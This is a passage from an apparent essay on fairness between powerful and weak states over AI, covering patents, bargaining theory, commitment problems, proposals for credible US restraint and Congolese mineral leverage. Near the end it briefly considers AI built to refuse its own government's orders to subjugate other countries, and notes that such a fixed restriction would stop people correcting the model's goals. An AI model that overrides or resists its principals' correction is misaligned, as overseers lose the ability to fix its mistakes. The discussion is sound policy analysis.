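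The Health Impact Fund, a revised version that Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis set out in 2008, avoids this last problem by dividing a fixed annual sum among drug makers according to the health gained from their drugs. If the sum is $6 billion and one drug accounts for 5 percent of the health gained, its maker receives $300 million. The assessors save nothing by lowering that share, because the money would go to the makers of other drugs. They would still have to separate the effects of the drug from those of the bed nets, and governments would still have to keep paying.

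The institute needs money from governments too. Buchanan and colleagues reply that a reserve for occasional compensation is smaller than a permanent reward fund, and that the World Bank already holds pledges of this kind. They may be right if companies give in to the threat, but if companies resisted, the institute would have to pay often and would need a budget closer to Pogge's. Buchanan and colleagues also concede that their institute does little to create new medicines, because a drug must exist before anyone can license it. The two schemes would therefore work better together than either would alone.

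### Would powerful states ratify it?

The institute would need the United States, Japan and the European Union, which are home to most of the companies it would regulate. Buchanan and colleagues offer these governments four reasons to join. Faster diffusion would help the world economy grow, and compulsory licensing would become less arbitrary. Companies that priced fairly could point to a ruling in their favour, which drug makers lacked during the campaigns over AIDS medicines. Rich countries could also repair the reputation they damaged by breaking promises on farm trade.

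Buchanan and colleagues' point about arbitrary licensing is probably their most persuasive, but it weakens their claim that developing countries have little to lose. These countries could still issue licences on their own, but Buchanan and colleagues expect that a licence would be hard to defend in public if the institute had rejected it or never considered it. The institute would therefore make it safer for a poor country to issue an approved licence but riskier to issue an unapproved one. A government that expected to lose in the assembly might reasonably prefer the present rules.

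Seventeen years later no such institute exists. Few governments ever considered the design, so this does not prove that it was bad. But the American government has since called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme", and it is very unlikely to let a body with eight seats for NGOs rule on its companies' patents. A group of smaller states could adopt the procedure among themselves, but they would have less money for compensation, and a patent owner might sue one of them under an investment treaty.

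### When the obstacle isn't a patent

A compulsory licence removes the part of the price that comes from having no competitors. It works well for pills, which are usually cheap to make once invented, but it would not help the clinics in the hypothetical case.

| | Patented pill | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price with no competition | $42 | $42 |
| Cost of supplying one more | $0.20 | $2 |
| Likely price after a licence | about $0.20 | about $2 |
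| What the clinic can pay | $1 | $1 |

The licence cuts the price of a consultation by $40, but the price is still a dollar too high. Someone still has to provide $100 million a year or wait until computing costs half as much. The institute would not act in this case, because its rules require evidence that a licence would remove the obstacle.

Even a clinic that could pay $2 might get nothing from a licence, because permission to copy a model is useless without its weights (the numbers set during training), which developers often keep secret. Buchanan and colleagues foresaw a similar problem with manufacturing secrets and allowed extra payments to owners who cooperate. The new supplier would also need chips and people who can run the system. A company that licenses its patent can still make the product, but it cannot sell computing time that goes to a clinic. Compulsory sharing of computing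 power would therefore take more from the owner than compulsory patent licensing, and meet more resistance.

### Access or checks?

If the wrong is domination, the clinics may not need to own the technology. To be secure against its water company, a household needs a regulator, a court and a right to be supplied, not its own reservoir. A government can protect people either by limiting the stronger party's power or by making them less dependent on it. An enforceable contract would limit the company's power over the ministry, while a second supplier or a copy of the model on local servers would make the ministry less dependent on the company. A second supplier would offer less protection if both companies are American, because one export rule could stop both.

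This suggests that non-domination requires checks more than wide access. But checks between states are weak, because no court can reliably compel a great power. Even a good contract is of little use to officials who have never run such a system and can't tell whether an update has made it worse. A weaker party therefore needs some skill and capacity of its own for the checks to work, though not as much as the leader has.

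A regulator can stop the other growers from bullying the coffee farmer without remedying her exclusion. She still has to find a buyer, so she needs an agent or another way to sell. By Anderson's standard, she is owed enough access to take part as an equal. Where a technology can also serve as a weapon, wide access may give new people the power to dominate others, which is a reason to prefer checks or supervised use.

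A group around the Harvard political philosopher Danielle Allen applies similar ideas to AI under the name power-sharing liberalism. Allen's book *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023) treats the freedom to take part in government as no less important than freedom from interference, and aims for "difference without domination", in which people may differ in wealth or position as long as nobody gains control over others. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, object that a handful of executives and investors in Silicon Valley control the technology's progress. They give governments six tasks:

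- reduce the harm from producing and using AI;
- block people who would misuse it;
- detect new capabilities and keep humans in control of them;
- direct development towards public goods;
- train people, including those whom governments will need;
- strengthen the public's ability to steer technology democratically.

The last task separates their approach from ordinary risk regulation. They discuss software that helps judges decide on bail. If its training data reflect racial bias, the software will repeat that bias, though better data may help. But judges may also come to rely on the software and hand over more of their decisions to it, which can weaken the courts even if its predictions are good. Coeckelbergh's *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance* (2025) also draws on republican thought and criticises the habit of leaving such political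 choices to technical experts.

Allen and colleagues write mainly for national governments, and their proposals suit the United States, though they think other countries could adapt them. This leaves the clinics unprotected, because American voters could win complete control over the firm and then decide to cut off its foreign customers. The voters would be free, in Pettit's sense, in their dealings with the firm, but they would dominate the ministry abroad, which has no vote in American elections and would have only the protections it could negotiate.

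## What does bargaining between unequals produce?

The protections a ministry can negotiate depend largely on what would happen to it if the talks failed. Bargaining theorists call this outcome its disagreement point, or fallback. The stronger party is the one with the better fallback, and it usually gets better terms even without making a threat.

### Nash's rule

The American mathematician John Nash gave the standard account of how fallbacks affect a deal. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he imagined two highly rational people who are equally good at bargaining and know each other's preferences. He did not try to predict their offers. He listed conditions that their agreement should meet:

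- they never settle on a deal if another available deal would be better for both;
- if their situations are identical, they gain equally;
- if they would choose a deal from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still includes it;
- the units in which anyone measures a party's satisfaction make no difference to the deal.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. Under this rule, the two sides choose the deal with the largest product of their gains over their fallbacks.

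Suppose an agreement between a leader and a latecomer would be worth 100, and their fallbacks are 40 and 10. If the leader's share is *x*, the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks is (*x* − 40)(90 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 65.

| Split (leader/latecomer) | Leader's gain | Latecomer's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 60/40 | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| 65/35 | 25 | 25 | 625 |
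| 75/25 | 35 | 15 | 525 |

In effect, each side first takes its fallback, and the two then divide the remaining 50 equally. In the invented freeze, under Nash's rule, the leader pays the latecomer 10, because each side then gains 5.

The proof starts by rescaling each side's satisfaction so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each side a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that deal, and the first deal otherwise, would have a larger product. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the gains add up to at most 2. In that set, the first two conditions select a gain of 1 for each side. By the third condition, removing the deals that were never available doesn't change the choice.

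The two sides gain equally only if they can transfer value freely. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money and can only swap belongings. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, so Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. If they could also pay each other, and valued a dollar equally, each would gain 9. Bargaining over several things at once also helps, because each side can give up things the other values more. Jack's pen, for example, is worth 1 to him and 10 to Bill.

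### Threats

Nash's 1950 theory assumes that neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent. This rules out threats, so he extended the theory in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In the extended version, each side announces what it will do if the talks fail, and those announcements determine what each side gets if there is no agreement.

Suppose the leader can threaten to cut off supplies that the latecomer relies on. The cutoff would reduce the latecomer's fallback from 10 to 0 and cost the leader 5 in lost sales. The fallbacks become 35 and 0, which leaves 65 to divide equally, so the split is 67.5 to 32.5. The leader gains 2.5 without cutting off any supplies. A threat raises a party's share by half the difference between the harm that carrying it out would do to the other side and the harm it would do to the party itself. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) describe the general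 result, in which the parties cooperate to make the total as large as possible and then share it according to their power to threaten.

The threat has to be credible, though. If the talks failed, the leader would have 40 by doing nothing and 35 by carrying out the threat, so it would rather do nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that bargaining power often comes from giving up that kind of choice. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Even a price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

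Schelling concluded that "weakness is often strength". A negotiator whose legislature has fixed her position, and won't meet again for months, can't give way even if she wants to. Governments also make public statements before talks so that any concession will look like a defeat at home. If both sides commit themselves to incompatible positions, the deal can fail even though both wanted it.

A similar doubt applies to the leader's original fallback of 40. An even split gives the leader 50, so it would lose 10 by walking out over such an offer. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton argued in 1989 that a threat to leave is credible only if the party would get more by leaving than by staying (quoted in Vohra and Ray, 2025, *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*). On their account, the leader's 40 is irrelevant unless it is offered less than that, and two equally patient parties would settle on 50/50. Participants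 in their laboratory experiment mostly bargained this way.

Which account applies depends on how the leader gets its 40. If it gets the 40 only by leaving the talks for good, Binmore and his colleagues are probably right. If it receives the 40 for as long as there is no deal, or if the talks might collapse without anyone deciding to end them, Nash's rule fits better. A state that leads in AI keeps developing and selling it during the talks. Without a deal, this leader gets 10 less than it would from an even split, while the latecomer gets 40 less. The leader can therefore refuse 50/50 and expect the latecomer to give way first.

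### Is 65 to 35 just?

Both sides do better at 65/35 than with no deal, but that is also true of 50/50 and 45/55. Mutual benefit can't justify one of these splits over another, so anyone who defends 65/35 as a just split needs a further argument.

In 1955, the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite used bargaining theory to divide evenings between two musicians who live next door to each other. Each would most like to play alone. Failing that, the trumpeter would rather they both played than neither, while the pianist would rather neither did. The pianist would suffer more if they failed to agree, so Braithwaite gave the trumpeter 26 evenings out of every 43. Rawls called this dividing by "threat advantage" and thought it had nothing to do with justice, since the trumpeter gets more evenings only because he minds noise less.

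Rawls later explained that bargaining advantages build up in any society through historical accident, and that a fair agreement on its basic rules has to remove them (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). He had no objection to haggling over a car once the basic rules are fair. But states bargain over the basic rules themselves, without a fair system already in place.

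Nash's rule can also penalise need. Suppose two people have to divide $100 and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One is rich and values every dollar equally. The other is poor, so the first few dollars matter far more to her than the last few, and her satisfaction rises with the square root of the money. Maximising the product of their satisfactions gives the rich person about $67 and the poor one about $33. The poor person gets less because she is more afraid of ending up with nothing. Under most theories of justice, her greater need would be a reason to give her more.

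The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier made the best-known attempt to base justice on bargaining. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that people who each pursue their own interest often end up with a worse result for everyone. They therefore have reason to accept limits on what they do, and he thinks those limits are morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, theories of this type justify a rule on the grounds that everyone affected would agree to it for their own reasons. The leader and the latecomer can therefore agree on what is just without sharing a religion or ideal.

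Gauthier divides the gains by comparing concessions. Each party starts by claiming the most it could get without driving the other away, which is 90 for the leader and 60 for the latecomer. Each claim is 50 above that party's fallback. At 65/35, each party gives up 25 of that 50. Any other split would make one of them concede more than half, and Gauthier thinks a rational party would refuse to concede a larger proportion than the other. His rule gives the same split as Nash's here but can give a different one when the parties cannot trade shares one for one.

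Gauthier rules out some fallbacks as starting points with a version of the Lockean proviso, which forbids one party from improving its own position by making another worse off than if the first party were absent. The leader's threat to reduce the latecomer to 0 therefore does not count, and the split returns to 65/35. The proviso can also change the starting figures. If the leader earns 10 of its 40 from factories whose smoke lowers the latecomer's fallback by 10, the corrected fallbacks are 30 and 20, and the just split is 55/45.

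He illustrated this with a society of masters and slaves. The masters offer to stop using force if the slaves promise to go on serving them. Both sides would gain, because the masters would no longer have to pay for whips and guards and the slaves would no longer be beaten. But once they are free, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, since only the coercion made the bargain look attractive.

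The proviso makes Gauthier's theory much more appealing, but it is hard to apply to states. Someone would have to estimate how rich each country would be if none had ever harmed another, and the leader and the latecomer would each produce an estimate that suited them. The proviso also does nothing for people who have little to offer. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit does not cover those who can't contribute to it, such as people with very severe disabilities. A country with no minerals, no large market and no chip factories has few claims under his theory unless someone has harmed it.

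In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry contrasted justice as mutual advantage with justice as impartiality. Under mutual advantage, the terms have to follow bargaining power, because otherwise the stronger party would do better by ignoring them. Impartiality instead requires terms that nobody, however weak, could reasonably reject. Barry preferred impartiality. He objected that mutual advantage would let the strong exploit anyone who cannot resist, which is close to the opposite of what people usually mean by justice.

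Barry's objection seems correct, but Gauthier can tell the leader why it should keep a 65/35 agreement, while Barry's appeal to impartiality depends on the leader wanting to be able to defend its conduct to others. Some governments plainly do not care much about that. Impartiality also doesn't automatically mean a 50/50 split, since a much poorer latecomer might reasonably reject that too.

Some economists treat Nash's rule as a standard of fairness because they think reasonable people would accept his conditions. But Nalebuff (2019) points out that the same conditions can lead to a different deal if the parties measure what each gives up from its best outcome instead of what each gains over its worst. Vohra and Ray also question whether each side should get its fallback before the parties share the rest. They suggest a "pragmatic ethic" of coming as close to equal shares as possible without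 causing anyone to walk out. If the leader could get its 40 only by leaving, this would again give a 50/50 split.

### How the weaker party can get more

Under Nash's rule, a weaker party can raise its share by half a point for each point it adds to its own fallback or takes off the other side's. The table compares three methods using invented figures.

| Latecomer's position | Leader's fallback | Latecomer's fallback | Split |
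|---|---|---|---|
| No leverage | 40 | 10 | 65/35 |
| It has another supplier | 40 | 30 | 55/45 |
| It can withhold a needed input | 20 | 6 | 57/43 |
| It can withhold recognition | 34 | 8 | 63/37 |

Another supplier is usually the safest of these, because the latecomer doesn't have to threaten anyone. The latecomer's own capacity has the same effect. The health ministry that closed its training college weakened its position in every later negotiation with the AI firm. Jahangir and Hendrix report that at the UN in September 2026, India's foreign minister defended each country's right to develop its own models. Even an Indian model somewhat worse than the leader's would get India better terms when it buys the leader's model.

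Threatening to withhold an input works if the leader believes the threat and would lose more than the supplier. In the table, the leader would lose 20 and the supplier 4. The advantage shrinks each time a supplier uses it, because buyers look for substitutes and other countries open mines.

Recognition means treating a rule or an institution as legitimate. A leader can enforce its rules more easily if other states accept them, so their refusal makes enforcement harder. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the General Assembly that trust in international cooperation would not return without reform of the Security Council, where no African state has a permanent seat, according to SAnews' *UN reform critical to restoring trust in multilateralism* (2026). He recalled that the Assembly had condemned apartheid as a crime against humanity sixty years earlier. In 1974 it also barred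 the apartheid government's delegation from its session. White rule lasted another twenty years, so withholding recognition works slowly even when most states do it. It has less effect on a government that wants no common rules. The American president, for example, rejects international oversight of AI and is unlikely to concede much for other states' approval.

Weak states can also form a coalition, although the leader may be able to divide them. In Vohra and Ray's model, a possible coalition, unlike a fallback, affects the deal only if its members would do better by leaving. If a leader and two latecomers can create 120 together and each would get nothing alone, each receives 40. If the two latecomers could create 60 between them, or 30 each, the split would stay the same, because they already get more. If they could create 90, or 45 each, they would leave.

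The leader still doesn't have to offer 45 to both. If it gives 45 to one of them, that country has no reason to leave, and the other cannot leave alone. In the model, the leader and the second latecomer then split the remaining 75 equally, getting 37.5 each. The second latecomer ends up worse off than if no coalition had been possible. If the latecomers could commit to refusing separate offers, each would get 45 and the leader only 30.

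### Cobalt and computing

The Democratic Republic of the Congo was one of two African governments that tried to use their minerals as leverage over AI in September 2026. Its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, reminded the General Assembly that her country is the world's largest producer of cobalt and a major producer of copper, and that the growth of AI infrastructure depends on such minerals. She said the country no longer wished to be only the subsoil of the world economy and meant to become "a workshop, a laboratory and a sovereign partner" (translated from the French in allAfrica's *81e Assemblée générale de l'ONU, New York* (2026)). She wanted it to process the metals at home, make battery materials and train engineers. She also supported a proposed UN fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries.

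Lamola made a similar case the next day. He said that Africa has the world's largest reserves of critical minerals and a young population ready to refine them and to do AI research (SAnews, *Inequality threatens promise of development and democracy*, 2026). He also wanted Africa to help write the rules for AI. In October he warned of a new "scramble for Africa" as foreign powers compete for its minerals (Patel, *Lamola warns of new 'scramble for Africa'*, 2026).

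Neither government was reported to have threatened to stop exports. Their speeches read more like an offer to trade across issues, as Bill and Jack did. Training a thousand Congolese engineers would cost a leading AI state very little and could be worth a great deal to DR Congo. A secure supply of cobalt might be worth more to a buyer than what DR Congo would give up by promising it.

DR Congo could credibly threaten to restrict cobalt supply, because it has done so before. It mines about 70 percent of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, by which time the price had more than doubled. But cobalt matters little to AI, so DR Congo has less power over the industry than its market share suggests. Most cobalt goes into batteries for phones and cars, and many carmakers can switch to batteries without it. Data centres need far more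 copper, which DR Congo also mines, but buyers can get that from Chile, Peru and elsewhere. Chinese companies also own most of the large Congolese cobalt mines and refine most of the metal, so a new ban would hurt them well before it affected American AI laboratories.

A ban would also be expensive for DR Congo, which earns most of its export income from minerals. The country needs foreign help as well. Suminwa told the Assembly that it still faces a war led by Rwanda through the M23 armed group, and that for millions of Congolese the peace agreement signed in Washington in June 2025 "remains only a promise", according to allAfrica's *'Peace Remains Only a Promise' for Millions in Eastern DR Congo* (2026). A government that wants Washington to put pressure on Rwanda will hesitate to cut off American buyers. The state also does not control all of its mineral supply, because militias in the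 east live partly off the trade. The African Mirror reported that in July President Félix Tshisekedi described the country as one the world cannot do without, but unusually exposed to exploitation.

Both governments have looked for allies. In July, DR Congo's foreign minister asked the Security Council to support a "group of friends" on the governance of natural resources, according to Radio Okapi's *Devant l’ONU, la RDC appelle à la création d’un «Groupe des amis»* (2026). Suminwa then proposed a global framework for mineral supply chains, under the UN and with the African Union, that would trace minerals, protect workers and share the value more fairly. Lamola wants more trade within southern Africa so that its economies can withstand outside shocks, which would improve their fallbacks. He also cited a report's proposal for a "Borrowers' Club" of indebted countries. Separate deals could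 undermine these efforts, because each one gives the country that signs it less reason to hold out with the others. DR Congo itself signed a minerals partnership with the United States in December 2025.

DR Congo's demand to refine its metals at home may matter more in the long run than anything it could gain by withholding ore. China's power over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, comes mostly from its refineries. After China tightened its export controls in October 2025, the United States agreed within weeks to a truce in which both sides suspended restrictions. China could also afford the lost sales far more easily than DR Congo could. If DR Congo refined its own cobalt, it would have a better fallback in every later negotiation, and buyers who expect this have a reason to keep the refineries elsewhere.

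## Why do promises to share power later fail?

DR Congo could promise those buyers never to use its refineries against them, but nobody could hold a later government to that promise. The buyers might therefore obstruct the refineries even if they would accept a richer DR Congo that kept its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

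### Why fight when a deal would be cheaper?

The best-known analysis of the problem, Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to each side on average, so both would do better with a 50/50 split, or even with 45/55. Fearon proved that such deals exist under very broad conditions, yet states still go to war.

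He set aside leaders who are irrational or who leave the costs to their citizens, and looked for reasons why sensible leaders might still fail to agree. He considered three:

- Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to misstate them, so talking may not reveal which deals the other would accept.
- The thing in dispute may be impossible to divide, such as a throne.
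- One side may be unable to bind itself to keep the deal.

Fearon found the second reason, indivisibility, the least convincing, because states can usually take turns or compensate each other with something else. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that it is a case of the third, the commitment problem. Two states could avoid fighting over an indivisible territory by drawing lots for it, with the same odds they would have in a war, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

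Missing information is close to what mistake theorists have in mind. A commitment problem fits neither of Alexander's diagnoses well, because both sides can know everything relevant, prefer the same deal to a fight, and still fight. Powell thought commitment problems explained some wars better than missing information does. After a few years of civil war, each side usually understands the other's strength and tactics, yet many such wars continue. Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 because it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

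### When offering everything today isn't enough

In an invented example, two states bargain over a prize of 100 this year and another of 100 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both prizes and each side loses 10. One state, the decliner, would have a 70 percent chance of winning now but only 30 percent next year. War now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the decliner and 50 to its rival, the riser. Both would prefer a deal that gives the decliner 140 and the riser 60. For instance, the decliner could take all of this year's prize and 40 of next year's.

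By next year, a war over the second prize would be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to the decliner. The riser can therefore cut the promised 40 to 20, and the decliner will accept because fighting would get it no more. The decliner foresees this. Even if the riser offers it everything available this year, peace is worth at most 100 + 20 = 120 to it, less than it expects from war now, so it fights. The riser gets only 50 from the war and would have preferred to bind itself to giving the 40.

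If the declining side had a 50 percent chance of winning next year, it could get 40 by fighting then. Peace could be worth up to 140 to it, so a deal would be possible.

These figures are based on Fearon's assumption that the riser sets next year's terms and leaves the decliner only what it could get by fighting. Powell used a looser limit, under which the riser may keep as little as it could get by fighting and leave the rest to the decliner.

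| Decliner's chance of winning next year | War now | Best peace if the riser sets next year's terms | Best peace on Powell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 130 | 140 | 160 |
| 30% | 130 | 120 | 140 |
| 10% | 130 | 100 | 120 |

At 30 percent, the outcome depends on who has more bargaining power in next year's talks. If the two sides followed Nash's rule and shared next year's savings equally, peace would be worth exactly 130 to the decliner, who would be indifferent between peace and war. At 10 percent, the deal fails whatever we assume about the talks.

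Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than a fight would destroy. In the 10 percent case, the riser can secure 50 by fighting this year and 80 by fighting next year, a rise of 30, while war destroys only 20. In the 30 percent case, the rise is only 10. The speed of the shift also matters, because the riser can hand over only what it has today and must promise the rest. If power shifts slowly, the decliner can still enforce the next instalment when it falls due. Powell showed that the same condition covers surprise attacks and disputes over territory that provides military strength.

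Raising the cost of war does less to prevent it than one might expect. If war cost each side 30 instead of 10, fighting now would be worth 110 to the decliner. But the decliner would then gain nothing by fighting next year, so peace would be worth at most 100 to it. In this example, the decliner prefers peace only if the cost exceeds 40.

The declining state in this account fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, not a later attack by its rival. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders watched Russia's army grow. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubted that this fear caused the war by itself, but he thought it made Berlin much more willing to risk war.

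### Bargaining over the shift itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objected to the whole argument on the grounds that a state that would be attacked for growing too fast could choose to grow more slowly. In the example, the riser could give up enough of its new strength to keep the decliner's chance at 50 percent. It would hand over about 90 of this year's prize but keep 60 of next year's, finishing with about 70, well above the 50 it gets from war. Chadefaux proved that if states can trade the sources of power as freely as they trade the prize, they never fight, however large or fast the shift would have been.

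States have made deals of this kind. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States destroyed 15 ships and 11 unfinished ones, although it was on course to overtake the British fleet. In 1951 France and West Germany put their coal and steel, which they would have needed for another war, under a joint authority. A less admirable deal came in 1772, after Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, when the powers restored the balance by giving Austria a piece of Poland.

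Chadefaux also explained when such bargaining breaks down. It can fail when a change in power can't be divided into smaller steps. A state can reduce its fleet gradually, for example, but not acquire its first nuclear weapon that way. Disarming to satisfy one rival also makes a state weaker against the others, and its next government may reverse the policy. Finally, military strength may be inseparable from prosperity. Chadefaux's example is China, which might not slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours.

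This last obstacle is probably the most serious for AI. A treaty can ban battleships without harming fishing boats, but a model that is good at finding flaws in software can be used to repair a hospital's network or to break into it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for arms control, in which states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

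Secrecy makes matters worse. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) found that peace holds when everyone can see a state's military investments, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from making dangerous ones. If the state can invest in secret, its rivals may attack without firm evidence. Inspections could reduce the secrecy, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that they must reveal enough to prove compliance without making the inspected state less secure. An inspector who studies a frontier model closely enough to confirm what it can't do may also learn how to build one.

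### Making American restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies these ideas to the United States. It considers a future in which AI gives the country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every domain indefinitely. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming might attack first. To prevent this, the United States would want to promise credibly that it would never use its advantage to threaten another state's survival.

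This restraint is narrow, since a country that kept the promise could still charge foreign clinics whatever it liked. Patell and Guest argue that it serves American interests, because a war with a major power would be terrible even for the winner. They focus on the government although companies build the models, partly because rivals may not distinguish much between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

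The promise is harder to believe than an ordinary treaty for two reasons. Penalties that look severe today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. Intentions can also change, because officials leave and power may corrupt those who stay. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that trusts today's government will hold off only if the chance of such a change is below its loss from war divided by its loss from subjugation. If subjugation would be ten times as bad as war, the rival will attack when that chance is above 10 percent.

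Spending money only to prove good faith doesn't help, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount and wait. It would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war. A public promise is somewhat better, because breaking it damages the country's reputation. But that damage would have to outweigh everything an aggressive government hoped to gain from domination. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and foreign governments might no longer have the power to do so.

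*Hedging for Better Bets*, a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, offers more hope that signals can work. In its model, the declining state practises limited containment, which leaves a hostile rising state with less to gain from feigning friendship. The rising state's cooperation then reveals enough about its intentions to prevent war, even when power shifts a great deal. This probably works less well if the rising state expects an advantage so large that containment would no longer matter.

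Patell and Guest list several measures that the United States could begin soon.

| Measure | What the United States gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Little | Talk is cheap, and it reveals little about intentions after a huge gain in power |
| Writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave | Some military uses of the models | Training doesn't reliably make models comply |
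| Chips that block dangerous capabilities | Those capabilities | The technology may take years, and ordinary AI research could still lead to weapons |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Some choice over appointments | Foreigners may not know the record, and officials may change |
| Audits and public procedures for changing a government model's rules | Speed and some secrecy | They add only a little friction |
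| More oversight of secret AI weapons programmes | Secrecy | It may suggest that such weapons are close and speed up a race |
| A stronger role for Congress in first strikes and covert action | Presidential freedom of action | Similar bills have failed, and loopholes are likely |

The loopholes can be large. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run cyberattack might not meet this definition, because it could involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon.

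Patell and Guest think several of these measures together might reassure a rival even if one alone would not. That seems right if the worry is a reckless president acting alone, but it is less convincing if the worry is a determined government with public support, because such a government could repeal all the measures.

Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals are meant to take the decision away from the government. The first is escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and keeps them if the United States breaks its promise. If the assets come back on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then to break it. Patell and Guest therefore suggest putting many AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. Americans could use the chips remotely as long as the United States kept its word, and the host could seize or destroy them if it did not.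 But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a country strong enough to subdue its rivals might be able to take the chips back by force. The host would also gain leverage over the United States in unrelated disputes.

A second proposal is to lock weapons so that they can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to confirm that the lock works and that it covers most of the American arsenal. The lock would also have to resist deception by either side, since Americans might fake an attack to release the weapons and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler lock that disables a missile when it enters certain territory would be harder to fool, because it would only have to detect the missile's location.

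The third is automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres when it detects an American first strike. A false alarm could be disastrous, and the government could build new data centres without the switch. Patell and Guest cite a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. European governments triggered that clause in 2025 and the sanctions returned, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. The clause also bound one of the weaker parties, and the strongest party seems much less likely to accept one.

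The most complete solution would be AI that is unable to help subjugate another country, or that refuses to do so even when its own government asks. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and anyone who holds its weights can easily remove the refusals. A rival would also need proof that no secret model exists, which might mean tracking computing power across the United States. Each model would have to pass the restriction on to any successor it helped to build. A restriction that lasting would itself be dangerous, because people who can't change a model's goals can't correct a mistake in them.

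### How far will AI shift power?

All of this matters only if AI shifts power greatly and quickly, and Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that it will. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a country would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear. It would have to counter submarines and mobile launchers as well as missile silos, and it could lose several cities if it failed once. Experts disagree widely about the risk of a preventive war over AI. Patell and Guest place the views of Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end of the range and those of Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low end.

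How much power shifts depends on whether the lead grows, not just on its size today. If China is nine months behind and stays there, power hardly shifts. But the gap could grow much larger if the leader's models speed up the development of their successors.

A rival may still attack when the shift in power is uncertain, because a rival acts on what it believes, but doubt makes the rival much easier to reassure. Suppose a rival with the earlier threshold of 10 percent is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and sees a 20 percent chance that the United States will abuse it. The rival attacks unless restraint measures cut that 20 percent by more than half. If the rival instead sees a 30 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, the overall risk is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3 percent, and the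 rival waits. It would wait even if it thought an American government with such power was 60 percent likely to abuse it. The modest measures in the table look far more useful in this second case, which is also more realistic.

### Promising money and promising restraint

A promise to pay is less fragile than a promise of restraint because the two sides can make the exchange in stages. In the hypothetical freeze, the leader has to pay the latecomer to take part. If it promises to pay at the end of the year, it may not bother once it has had its freeze. If it pays everything at the start, the latecomer may take the money and resume work. Monthly payments largely solve both problems because either side can stop as soon as the other does.

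Restraint is harder to exchange in stages because one breach may end the relationship. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting every day for years doesn't make them safer, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

Growth also affects promises to share money differently from promises of restraint. If a leader pledges $10 billion a year and its economy then grows tenfold, the pledge becomes easier to keep, but the money is a smaller share of what the leader has. A pledge of a percentage, such as the Windfall Clause proposed for AI companies, keeps pace with growth, but breaking it becomes more profitable. The temptation to break a promise of restraint grows with the leader's power. Signing before anyone knows who will lead may produce fairer terms, but whoever wins will still face that temptation.

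A latecomer can turn money into some power by spending a payment on chips, which may be the best use for it. The United States has a self-interested reason to reassure rivals that could threaten a preventive war, but Zambia can't, so that reason doesn't extend to it. A small state in that position would do well to prefer things it can hold now, such as trained engineers and computers on its own soil, to a larger share later.

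## How did earlier technologies divide strong and weak states?

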